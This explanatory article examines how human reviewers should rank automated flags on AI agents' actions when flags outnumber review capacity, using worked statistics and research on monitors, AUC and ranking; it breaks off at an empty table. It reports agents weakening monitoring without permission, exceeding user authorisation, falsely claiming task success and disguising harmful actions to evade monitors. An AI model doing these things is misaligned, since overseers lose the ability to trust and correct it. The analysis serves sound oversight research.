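# Ranking flagged AI actions for human review: what is missed when there are more flags than reviewers can check

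## More flagged actions than anyone can check

Organisations increasingly use AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. They edit files, run commands, send messages and sometimes move money. Some of these steps do harm, and people cannot read them all, so a common safeguard is an automated check that flags suspicious steps for human review. A check set broadly enough to miss little also flags a great many harmless steps, and there are soon more flags than anyone can read. Someone then has to decide which flagged steps to review first, and harmful steps low on the list go unseen.

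Agents are also taking more actions that need checking. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

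### From action to reader

An *action* is a single step by an agent: one command, one deleted file, one payment. The automated check may examine an action before it takes effect, when the check can still prevent harm, or afterwards, when it can only limit it. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, a classifier judges many commands before they run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how separate AI models go through transcripts of what AI companies' internal agents have already done and mark suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge.

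A *flag* marks an action that an automated check identifies as possibly harmful. The check also gives each flagged action a *score*, and reviewers start with the highest and work down the list until their time runs out. The number of actions they can examine in a given period is the *review budget*, written k, and the place in the ranked list where they stop is the *cut-off*. The *unread remainder* is every action that no person examines, including the flagged actions below the cut-off and all the actions that the check never flagged.

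The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful. *Precision* is the share of flagged (or reviewed) actions that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of all harmful actions that a given stage catches, and *recall at k* is the share that are among the k items reviewed. A check can have a recall of 95% while recall at k, which measures what reviewers actually see, is a small fraction of that. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the check flags. A check can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

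Reviewers cannot calculate recall from their own results, because it depends on harmful actions they never saw. A *random audit* reviews actions chosen at random, regardless of score, to estimate what the ranking misses. A *seeded test* plants a known harmful item among real ones to see whether anyone catches it. Counts of harmful actions also give every miss equal weight. *Tail risk* is the risk from rare actions so harmful that missing one matters more than missing many ordinary ones. If reviewers catch 99 careless file edits but miss the deletion of a customer database, their recall is 99% even though they missed the most harmful action.

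### A million actions a week

A hypothetical company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a week, 100 of them harmful. Its check flags 95 of the 100 harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Its reviewers can read 500 actions a week, the equivalent of five people reading 20 each per working day.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Never flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
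| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The check produces about 10,100 flags, twenty times the review budget. Reading all of them would take about a hundred people.

How likely is it that a given flag points to a harmful action? Bayes' rule gives the answer. It converts the probability of a flag given harm, which the company can measure by testing its check, into the probability of harm given a flag, which is what a reviewer wants to know. With H for harmful and F for flagged:

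P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)]

= (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

The precision is about 0.9%, or one harmful action in every 106 flags. It is this low because the 1% error rate applies to 999,900 harmless actions, while the 95% success rate applies to only 100 harmful ones.

If the reviewers read 500 flags in random order, they can expect to find 500 × 0.0094, or about 5, harmful actions. Recall at 500 is therefore about 5%, although the check itself has a recall of 95%. About 90 harmful actions are in the unread flags, and another 5 were never flagged. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they read, which is optimistic because people who read mostly harmless items tire and grow careless.

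The check is still useful. Without it, reviewers drawing 500 actions at random from the full million would expect to find 0.05 harmful ones a week, or one every twenty weeks. With the flags, they can expect to find about 94 times as many, though they still miss roughly 95 of the 100 harmful actions.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and real rates depend heavily on what counts as harmful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding transcripts. A session contains many actions, so this is not a rate per action. But if 1.9% of the company's actions were harmful, the same check would flag about 18,050 harmful actions and 9,810 harmless ones. A smaller share of the flags would be false alarms,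 with precision rising to 65%, and reviewers who read 500 flagged actions at random would find about 324 harmful ones. The shortage of reviewers would be worse, however, because they would catch under 2% of the 19,000 harmful actions.

### Why a narrower criterion does not remove the problem

The company could respond by making the check stricter, so that it flags only what reviewers have time to read. Suppose it raises the score an action needs to be flagged until only 500 actions a week qualify. Reviewers can then read every flag, so there is no longer a backlog.

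Yet these are the same 500 actions that would have topped the longer list, provided the company ranked that list by the same score. If h of them are harmful, reviewers find h harmful actions under either setting and miss the other 100 − h. Under the broad setting, 95 − h of the missed actions are flagged but fall below the cut-off, and 5 are never flagged. Under the narrow setting, none of the missed actions are flagged.

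It may even leave the company worse off, because the broad setting at least produces a set of 9,594 unread flags in which harmful actions are relatively concentrated. If h is 50, that set contains 45 harmful actions, about one in 213. Under the narrow setting, the 50 missed actions are spread across 999,500 unflagged actions, or one in 19,990. Anyone who later samples the unread actions, or runs a second check on them, would find harmful ones far more easily among the unread flags. Yet the narrow setting looks better on a weekly report, which would show high precision and no unread flags.

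The company would need a more accurate check to flag the same 95 harmful actions and stay within 500 flags. That check could flag no more than 405 harmless actions, or about one in 2,500 instead of one in 100. Moving the current check's threshold cannot cut the number of harmless actions flagged by a factor of about 25 and still catch the same 95 harmful ones.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show the same trade-off in a working product. The tool's "auto mode" uses a two-stage classifier instead of asking the user to approve each command. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks actions first, and a slower reasoning step then re-examines only those it flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline 0.4%. But the full pipeline also missed more of the actions it should have caught.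 On a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full pipeline 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

At those rates, the invented company would get about 85,000 false flags a week from the filter alone and about 4,000 from the full pipeline, but the full pipeline would catch about 83 harmful actions instead of 93. Reviewers would still get eight times as many flags as they can read. Anthropic's classifier blocks the action and lets the agent try another way, so a person does not need to read every flag. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases and may be too low. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode does not check some file edits at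 all, so those edits are never flagged for review.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its assessment of four such incidents, the initial scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts with internet access. Staff found those transcripts, and the incident, in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude take a second look at the 9.2 million that this search selected. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

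### The base-rate argument in computer security

Computer security researchers had worked through this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines programs that watch a computer network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how common something is when they judge evidence for it. In the paper's medical example, a patient tests positive on a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The patient's chance of having the disease is only about 1%.

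Axelsson then considered a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. By Bayes' rule, even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection.

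Axelsson concluded from this that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions. He also argued that one should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects, not against the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. By that standard, the invented company's check does poorly. It makes 9,999 false flags a week, but for half of its flags to be correct, it could make only 95, or about one per 10,500 harmless actions.

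For the same reason, the absence of a flag is less reassuring than it seems. Axelsson noted that when harmful events are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however bad the detector. In the company's case, an action without a flag has a 99.9995% chance of being harmless. If the check never flagged anything, that chance would still be 99.99%.

Axelsson compared published test results from real detectors of his time with his requirement. Several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so that between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. A few came close to the target, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, though he doubted how well those results would hold in the field. He acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective, that his model treated all intrusions as alike,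 and that nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. He thought that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, analyses policies that wait before responding to a signal, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as correct detections.

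Axelsson's argument carries over to AI agents with two adjustments. First, Axelsson worried mainly about trust. An officer might have time to read a hundred alarms a day, but will soon ignore them all if only two are real. The invented company has that problem and also lacks the reviewer hours to check every flag. Second, the low base rate makes reading flags in random order hopeless, but Bayes' rule, applied to a yes-or-no alarm, gives only the precision of the whole list. If the scores carry information about harm, a list with 0.9% precision overall can have much higher precision near the top.

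### A limited oversight budget in AI safety

AI safety researchers came to the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and somebody or something has to judge what it did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want to judge it by how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on easier signals, such as whether dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess. The paper describes a "limited oversight budget" and suggests combining a few thorough judgements with frequent use of an easier, imperfect one. An automated check with human reviewers behind it has the same structure. The paper also distinguishes between letting the system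 request judgements where they would teach it most and having judgements made on a random subset. Reviewers face the same choice whenever they decide how to use their reading time.

In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues considered human review as a guard against dangerous experiments by a learning system. They warned that the system may take too many exploratory actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. They wrote that review would work only if the system could identify which of its actions were genuinely risky and had a safe action to take while it waited for an answer.

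In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a system could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, meaning any action that the human overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances. They used three Atari video games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. They chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

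One of the authors watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the learning system was about to cause a catastrophe, this overseer substituted a safe move, and the system received a penalty. The authors then trained a "Blocker", an image classifier, on these interventions to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over for the next 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. They set its threshold low enough to avoid missing catastrophes, so it also blocked some harmless moves. These mistakes mattered little, because a wrongly blocked move in a video game takes up no reviewer's time.

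Without oversight, the systems caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the systems still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell by a factor of fifty, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the system learned to score more by dying in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty.

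The researchers also tried punishing catastrophes without blocking them, but the systems never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers found that the system forgot what it had learned about the penalty and had to incur it again. Supervision only at the start was therefore no substitute for a continuous check.

The most lasting part of the paper may be its estimate of human labour. Saunders and colleagues wrote the overseer's total time C as

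C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as training examples, and ρ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones. That makes ρ simply one divided by the base rate. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because an untrained system blunders constantly. Once the system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that ratio the same 120 examples would have cost 110 days of uninterrupted watching. The better the system behaves, the more a person has to watch to see it misbehave. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the dangerous places are hard to reach, the authors put the cost at a year or more.

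The formula shows how much reading flags save at the invented company. Among all its actions ρ is 10,000, so finding 120 harmful ones would take 1.2 million reads, or 46 years at 500 a week. Among flagged actions ρ is 106, so finding 120 would take about half a year. But the resulting sample is biased, because every example in it is of a kind that the check already recognises. Saunders and colleagues saw this difficulty when they proposed calling the human in only near unfamiliar or dangerous situations. They noted that the algorithm that decides when to call must have no false negatives, whereas the company's check misses five harmful actions a week.

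### What has changed since 2017

The Blocker learned from a human's examples, and collecting them was the main work. Companies can now give a language model written criteria instead. Auto mode's classifier works from a written template with more than twenty default rules on what to block, so people largely no longer need to watch an agent for days to train its overseer. They now spend their time reviewing the actions the classifier flags rather than labelling examples. In robotics, where a person used to watch and take over, *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a separate learned agent decide when to step in and keeps the human as a backup.

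Automated checks are also replacing human review in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default on several plans, and reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Human review also remains a bottleneck in training. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to run inside them. Most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

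*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this shift. Expensive human oversight of a limited number of actions will probably prevent harm in the average case, but it can miss rare failures, which may be the ones that cause significant harm. AI judges are cheaper and can cover far more actions, but they are less accurate and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

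Correspondingly few cases reach people. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to its safety and security staff. Many of those alerts came from its own deliberate tests. At Anthropic, about 50 cases a week reach manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document. Staff can read that many cases in full. OpenAI says that its monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence of good recall, but only for misbehaviour that employees notice without help.

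## How much harm a ranking can catch within a fixed budget

The invented company's reviewers find about 5 harmful actions a week if they read 500 of its 10,094 flags in random order. They will find more if they start with the highest-scoring flags, and how many more depends on how clearly the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

Suppose the scores of the flagged actions follow two normal distributions (bell curves), each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for the 9,999 harmless actions and 2 for the 95 harmful ones. The average harmful action then scores higher than almost 98% of the harmless ones, but the top 500 contain only about 58 of the 95 harmful actions. The other 37 fall below the cut-off, and the check never flagged 5 more, so 42 of the week's 100 harmful actions go unread.

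### Recall and precision at the cut-off

If h of the company's k highest-scoring actions are harmful, precision at k is h / k and recall at k is h / 100. With k fixed, only h can change, so the two rise and fall together, but they have different maximums. Only 95 of the company's flagged actions are harmful, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision at 500 of just 19%, although its recall at 500 would be 95%.

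To calculate h, one first needs the score t at the cut-off. Exactly 500 flagged actions must score above it:

9,999 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 95 × [1 − Φ(t − 2)] = 500

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. The solution is t ≈ 1.70. About 4.4% of the harmless actions (442) and 61.6% of the harmful ones (about 58) score above t. Precision at 500 is therefore 12%, and recall is 58%.

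By the same method, the cut-off has to drop to 0.38 to catch 90 of the 95 harmful actions (94.7%). But 35.2% of the harmless actions, or about 3,520, also score above 0.38. The company would need about 3,600 reviews a week, and therefore 36 reviewers instead of five.

| Reviews (k) | Score at cut-off | Harmful actions found | Precision at k | Recall at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.46 | 31 | 31% | 31% |
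| 500 | 1.70 | 58 | 12% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.32 | 71 | 7% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 83 | 4% | 83% |
| 3,610 | 0.38 | 90 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 10,094 | none | 95 | 0.9% | 95% |

Ranking lets reviewers find about twelve times as many harmful actions in 500 reviews, but each further review is less likely to find one. Around rank 500, one action in 27 is harmful, compared with one in 365 around rank 3,600.

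### What AUC leaves out

Researchers usually summarise a ranking with a different number, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. In the example, the difference between two such scores follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so

AUC = Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 0.92

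That means a harmful action ranks below a harmless one in 8% of comparisons. On average, 786 of the 9,999 harmless flags rank above each harmful action, and the reviewers can read only 500 flags. Most harmful actions still rank in the top 500, but a minority with very low scores raise the average.

The AUC gives every pair the same weight, wherever in the list it occurs. Clémençon and Vayatis, in *Ranking the Best Instances* (2007), objected that it therefore cannot distinguish between rankings that make the same number of mistakes in very different places. Three ways of ordering the company's flags show how much this matters:

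| Position of the 95 harmful flags | AUC | Found in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, as above | 0.92 | 58 |
| 80 at the very top, 15 scattered at random | 0.92 | 81 |
| All 95 directly below the 500 highest-scoring harmless actions | 0.95 | 0 |

In this extreme case, reviewers who use the ranking with the highest AUC find no harmful actions within their budget. A high AUC alone therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the part of the list that people read.

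AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items above each possible cut-off against the share of harmless items above it. The company's cut-off has a false positive rate of 4.4%, meaning that 4.4% of its harmless flags rank above the cut-off. The remaining 96% of the curve's width covers lower cut-offs that its reviewers will never reach.

Tests of real monitors show the same gap. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors meant to catch agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in material the agents read. One simple detector had an AUC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and calculated that, if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision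 ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for monitors that read a language model's internal activations as well as its visible behaviour. On one dataset, the monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of cases at a threshold certified to keep false positives below 5%. Some of the shortfall arises because certification is cautious. On unseen requests from a second dataset, a threshold certified for 5% produced only 2.1% false positives, and the monitor detected 71% of cases, still below the 80% target the researchers had set in advance.

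A test set can be too small to assess the top of a ranking, even when it is large enough to calculate an AUC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits detection at a 1% false positive rate for sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples, because a single false positive would put the rate above 1%.

One alternative is the partial AUC, which measures only the area within a chosen range of false positive rates. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) recommends it for uses such as medical diagnosis, where false positives lead to unnecessary biopsies. But Clémençon and Vayatis found that if the range ends where the top of the list ends, the ranking with the largest area is usually not the best one. A better ranking lets fewer harmless items into the top, so its area is measured over a narrower range. For a team that reads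 a fixed number of items, recall at k is simpler and directly measures the share of harmful items among those they read.

### Training a model for the top of the list

A company could also train its scoring model to rank accurately at the top of the list, instead of weighting all pairs equally. Clémençon and Vayatis fix the share u of items that someone will examine, which for the company's flags is 500/10,094, or about 5%. They first consider how to choose the right 5%, in any order, by minimising the number of harmful items below the cut-off plus the number of harmless items above it. They prove that the best choice is the items with the highest true probability of being harmful.

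Clémençon and Vayatis treat this as a preliminary exercise, but it is the company's problem, because reviewers who read all 500 actions do not need them in order. For users who also care about the order, they propose a "local AUC", the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one and also lies within the top share u. It equals the share of harmful items above the cut-off, minus a penalty for wrongly ordered pairs within the top. In the example this is 0.616 − 0.007, or about 0.61, which is much lower than 0.92.

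Clémençon and Vayatis also warn against first finding the best items and then independently training a ranking on those alone, because this does not generally produce the best list. Under their guarantee, halving the gap between the learned ranking and the best one of its type takes roughly four times as many training examples. The proof assumes that future items resemble the training examples and that the scores have no large clusters of ties. The paper offers no practical training algorithm.

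Boyd, Cortes and colleagues, in *Accuracy at the Top* (2012), supplied one. Their objective is the average of two error rates:

error = ½ × (share of harmless items above the cut-off + share of harmful items below it)

For the company this is ½ × (4.4% + 38.4%), or about 21%. It is difficult to minimise because the cut-off moves whenever the model changes. Boyd and colleagues replaced the two counts with smoother penalties and solved a separate optimisation for each training item, assuming each time that the item sat at the cut-off. They then kept the solution that placed its assumed item closest to the actual cut-off. The result is approximate and takes many optimisations, though these can run in parallel.

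They defined the top as a fraction of the list because a fixed number k does not carry over to lists of different lengths. For a review team, however, k is fixed and the number of flags varies. If the company's flags doubled one week, its 500 reviews would cover only the top 2.5%, and a model trained for the top 5% would be optimized for the wrong cutoff.

In one experiment, on 351 radar signals, Boyd and colleagues' method had a precision of 85% in the top 1% of the list. One rival method reached 35%, and another also reached 85%. Nearly two-thirds of the signals belonged to the class they were looking for, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare harm. *Surrogate Functions for Maximizing Precision at the Top* (2015) is more relevant because it uses seven datasets in which the sought-after class is a minority, in one case only 0.61% of items. Methods that used a close approximation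 to precision at k reached accurate solutions most consistently, while those with looser approximations varied widely or converged on poor solutions. Approximation is also a problem for the partial AUC. In *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that selecting the examples within its range is computationally intractable in general, and that most existing methods either have uncontrolled approximation error or scale badly.

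Training for the top helps when a model is too simple to rank everything well, because it shifts the model's mistakes lower in the ranking, but it cannot add information. In the running example, a higher score always means a higher probability of harm, so no reordering based on that score alone can put more than 58 harmful actions among the 500 reviewed. To find 90, the company would need a score that puts the two means about 3.4 standard deviations apart instead of 2, which would give an AUC of 0.99.

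### Selection for overestimates

Scores contain errors, and sorting by score brings the largest overestimates to the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is correct on average. In their illustration, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The effect weakens when the true values lie further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler corrected a mistake in their simulations in 2007.

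The company's list shows the same effect. Harmless flagged actions have an average score of 0, but the 442 in the top 500 average 2.1, about the same as harmful actions, which average 2. By Bayes' rule, a flagged action with a score of 2 has only a 6.6% chance of being harmful, so reviewers who take that score to mean "probably harmful" will usually be wrong. The chance exceeds 50% only above a score of about 3.3, which roughly 13 of the 10,094 flags reach.

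The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. If all the scores are equally noisy, this makes them more realistic but doesn't change their order, so reviewers still read the same 500 actions.

Adjusting for noise can change the order when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the check is less reliable on database commands, so that scores for harmless ones have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. About 20% of them would then score above 1.70, compared with 4.5% of other harmless actions. Database commands would crowd the top of the list because the check scores them less reliably. Adjusting for the noise would move many of them down and leave more reviews for other actions.

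The curse also affects the choice of scoring method. Suppose the company tries three methods that would each put 58% of harmful actions in the top 500, and tests each on a separate sample of 50 harmful actions. Each result has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of the three will average about 64% recall. The company should retest the chosen method on new cases before relying on that figure.

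### When scoring errors have heavy tails

If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score is good evidence of harm. Some distributions have heavier tails, which make extreme errors much more common. For example, an agent might run a harmless command that gets an enormous score because its text happens to match everything the check looks for.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this defeats selection altogether. They were studying the reward scores that developers use to train language models, but one of their models of optimisation is simply selection above a threshold. They write the measured score U as

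U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. At the company, V would be the part of the score that reflects actual harm. They prove that as the threshold t rises without limit, the average V of the selected items falls back to the average V of all items, if four conditions hold:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for it.
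- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Selecting items with extremely high scores is then no better than selecting at random. But if the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected items grows without limit.

Cauchy distributions look similar to normal distributions in the middle but have very heavy tails. If the running example used them instead, with the harmful scores 8 units above the harmless ones, the AUC would still be 0.92.

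| Reviews (k) | Harmful actions found, normal scores | Harmful actions found, heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 31 | 1 |
| 500 | 58 | 66 |

At 500 reviews, the heavy-tailed ranking is better. But its top 50 are almost all harmless actions whose scores have huge errors. Only about 1% of the top 50 are harmful, barely above the 0.94% for all flags. A company that responded to a staff shortage by reading only the very highest scores would find almost nothing. Reviewers can notice this failure because they read the top of the list. If the highest-scoring actions are harmful less often than those further down, the scores probably have heavy-tailed errors.

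It is unclear how often real scores behave this way. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on up to 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. But reward models are not misbehaviour monitors, and Kwa and colleagues note that errors in future models could have heavier tails.

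They also acknowledge that error and value are probably not independent in practice. This is the main objection in a review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier account of the work. A score that works well on ordinary cases may lose all connection to the truth on unusual ones, and a clever enough proposal could manipulate whoever judges it. The earlier account also points out that when error and value are related, selection can do worse than chance even if the evaluator's errors average zero. An agent that disguised its most harmful actions would create such a relation, because the evaluator's errors would be largest where the harm was greatest.

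### Tied scores from language-model judges

The examples so far assume that every action has its own score. Many companies instead ask a language model to judge each action with a "yes" or "no" or a mark out of ten. Thousands of actions may then share a score, and reviewers cannot use the ranking to decide which of those to read first.

Suppose a judge answers "yes" for every flagged action whose underlying score is above 1. It would answer "yes" for 80 of the harmful actions and 1,586 of the harmless ones. If the reviewers read 500 of these 1,666 at random, they would find about 24 harmful actions. If they read the 500 with the highest underlying scores instead, they would find 58. The judge detects 84% of the harmful actions, but its yes-or-no answers don't show which actions to review first. If the company breaks ties by time of arrival instead of at random, the reviewers will also miss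 whatever happens late in the week.

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings of chatbot answers clustered near the top of the scale and often tied. When the researchers asked for the same rating ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent answer. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of solutions to research-level mathematics problems, some judges spread their marks from 1 to 10, while others gave almost every solution close to a 10.

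Much of the lost information can be recovered from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word before it produces one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) scores an answer by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Two actions that both receive a "yes" can then have scores of 0.55 and 0.99. For marks on a scale, *TrustJudge* (2025) averages all possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely mark produced the most ties. Moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale greatly reduced ties for other ways of choosing a single mark, but not for that one. These methods need access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services restrict.

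Judges' scores are also often uncalibrated. For example, far fewer than 90% of the actions scored 0.9 may be harmful. This does not affect which 500 actions are at the top of a single judge's list, because correcting the scores without changing their order would leave the same actions there. But if a company merges scores from several judges, actions scored by the judge with the most inflated scores will fill the top of the combined list. Uncalibrated scores would also mislead a company that wanted to weigh probability against severity.

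### How well judges rank misbehaviour

Recent measurements of how well judges assess agents' work vary widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but has not. For example, a customer-service agent might announce a refund that appears nowhere in the database. Advani tested five language models as judges, each with five different prompts, and none had an AUC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges took confident closing statements as evidence of success, and such statements are very common in false successes. In the company's example, normally distributed scores with an AUC of 0.65 would put only about 13 harmful actions in the top 500.

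Simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same number of cases. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But judges are also limited by what they can see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a judge with an AUC of 0.433 on a similar customer-service benchmark. The judge gave successful runs a slightly higher average probability of failure (95.5%) than failed ones (93.7%). Success on that benchmark depends on the final state of a database. The conversation may not reveal that state, in which case a more capable judge reading only the conversation could not determine it either.

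Judges do better when the harm is visible in the actions. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal its user did not set. Running on an open model, it ranked hijacked sessions with an AUC of 0.93. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of the sessions flagged by its yes-or-no rule would be attacks. At the 0.94% rate of harm among the company's flags, the same error rates would lower that precision to about 5%.

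The monitor's one clear advantage over trained detectors was that it worked on unfamiliar material. Detectors trained on one benchmark ranked sessions from another no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs reached an AUC of 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it on the second benchmark alone. A trained detector may therefore beat a monitor on the kinds of cases it learned from, yet rank no better than chance when a company's agents start using new tools.

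Hardly any of this research tests rankings on harm as rare as a review team would face. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and that no evaluation varied that share. Their own figures for a 2% attack rate come from reweighting results on test sets with a higher share of attacks, which assumes that attacks look the same whether they are rare or common. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges monitoring commercial transaction agents, observes that research on judges usually measures whether they agree with human preferences, not what they miss.

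## Ranking by likelihood, by severity or by cost of review

Because recall gives every harmful action equal weight, a company that cares about the amount of damage needs a different score. It could rank by any of four quantities:

- the probability p that the action is harmful
- the expected harm, p × H, where H is the size of the harm if the action is harmful
- the preventable harm, p × H × s, where s is the share of that harm that a review would still avert
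- the preventable harm per minute, p × H × s / m, where m is the number of minutes the review takes

Suppose the invented company's check flags the four actions below, and one unit of harm is the damage from a bad edit to a settings file.

| Flagged action | p | H | Expected harm | s | Preventable harm | m | Preventable harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
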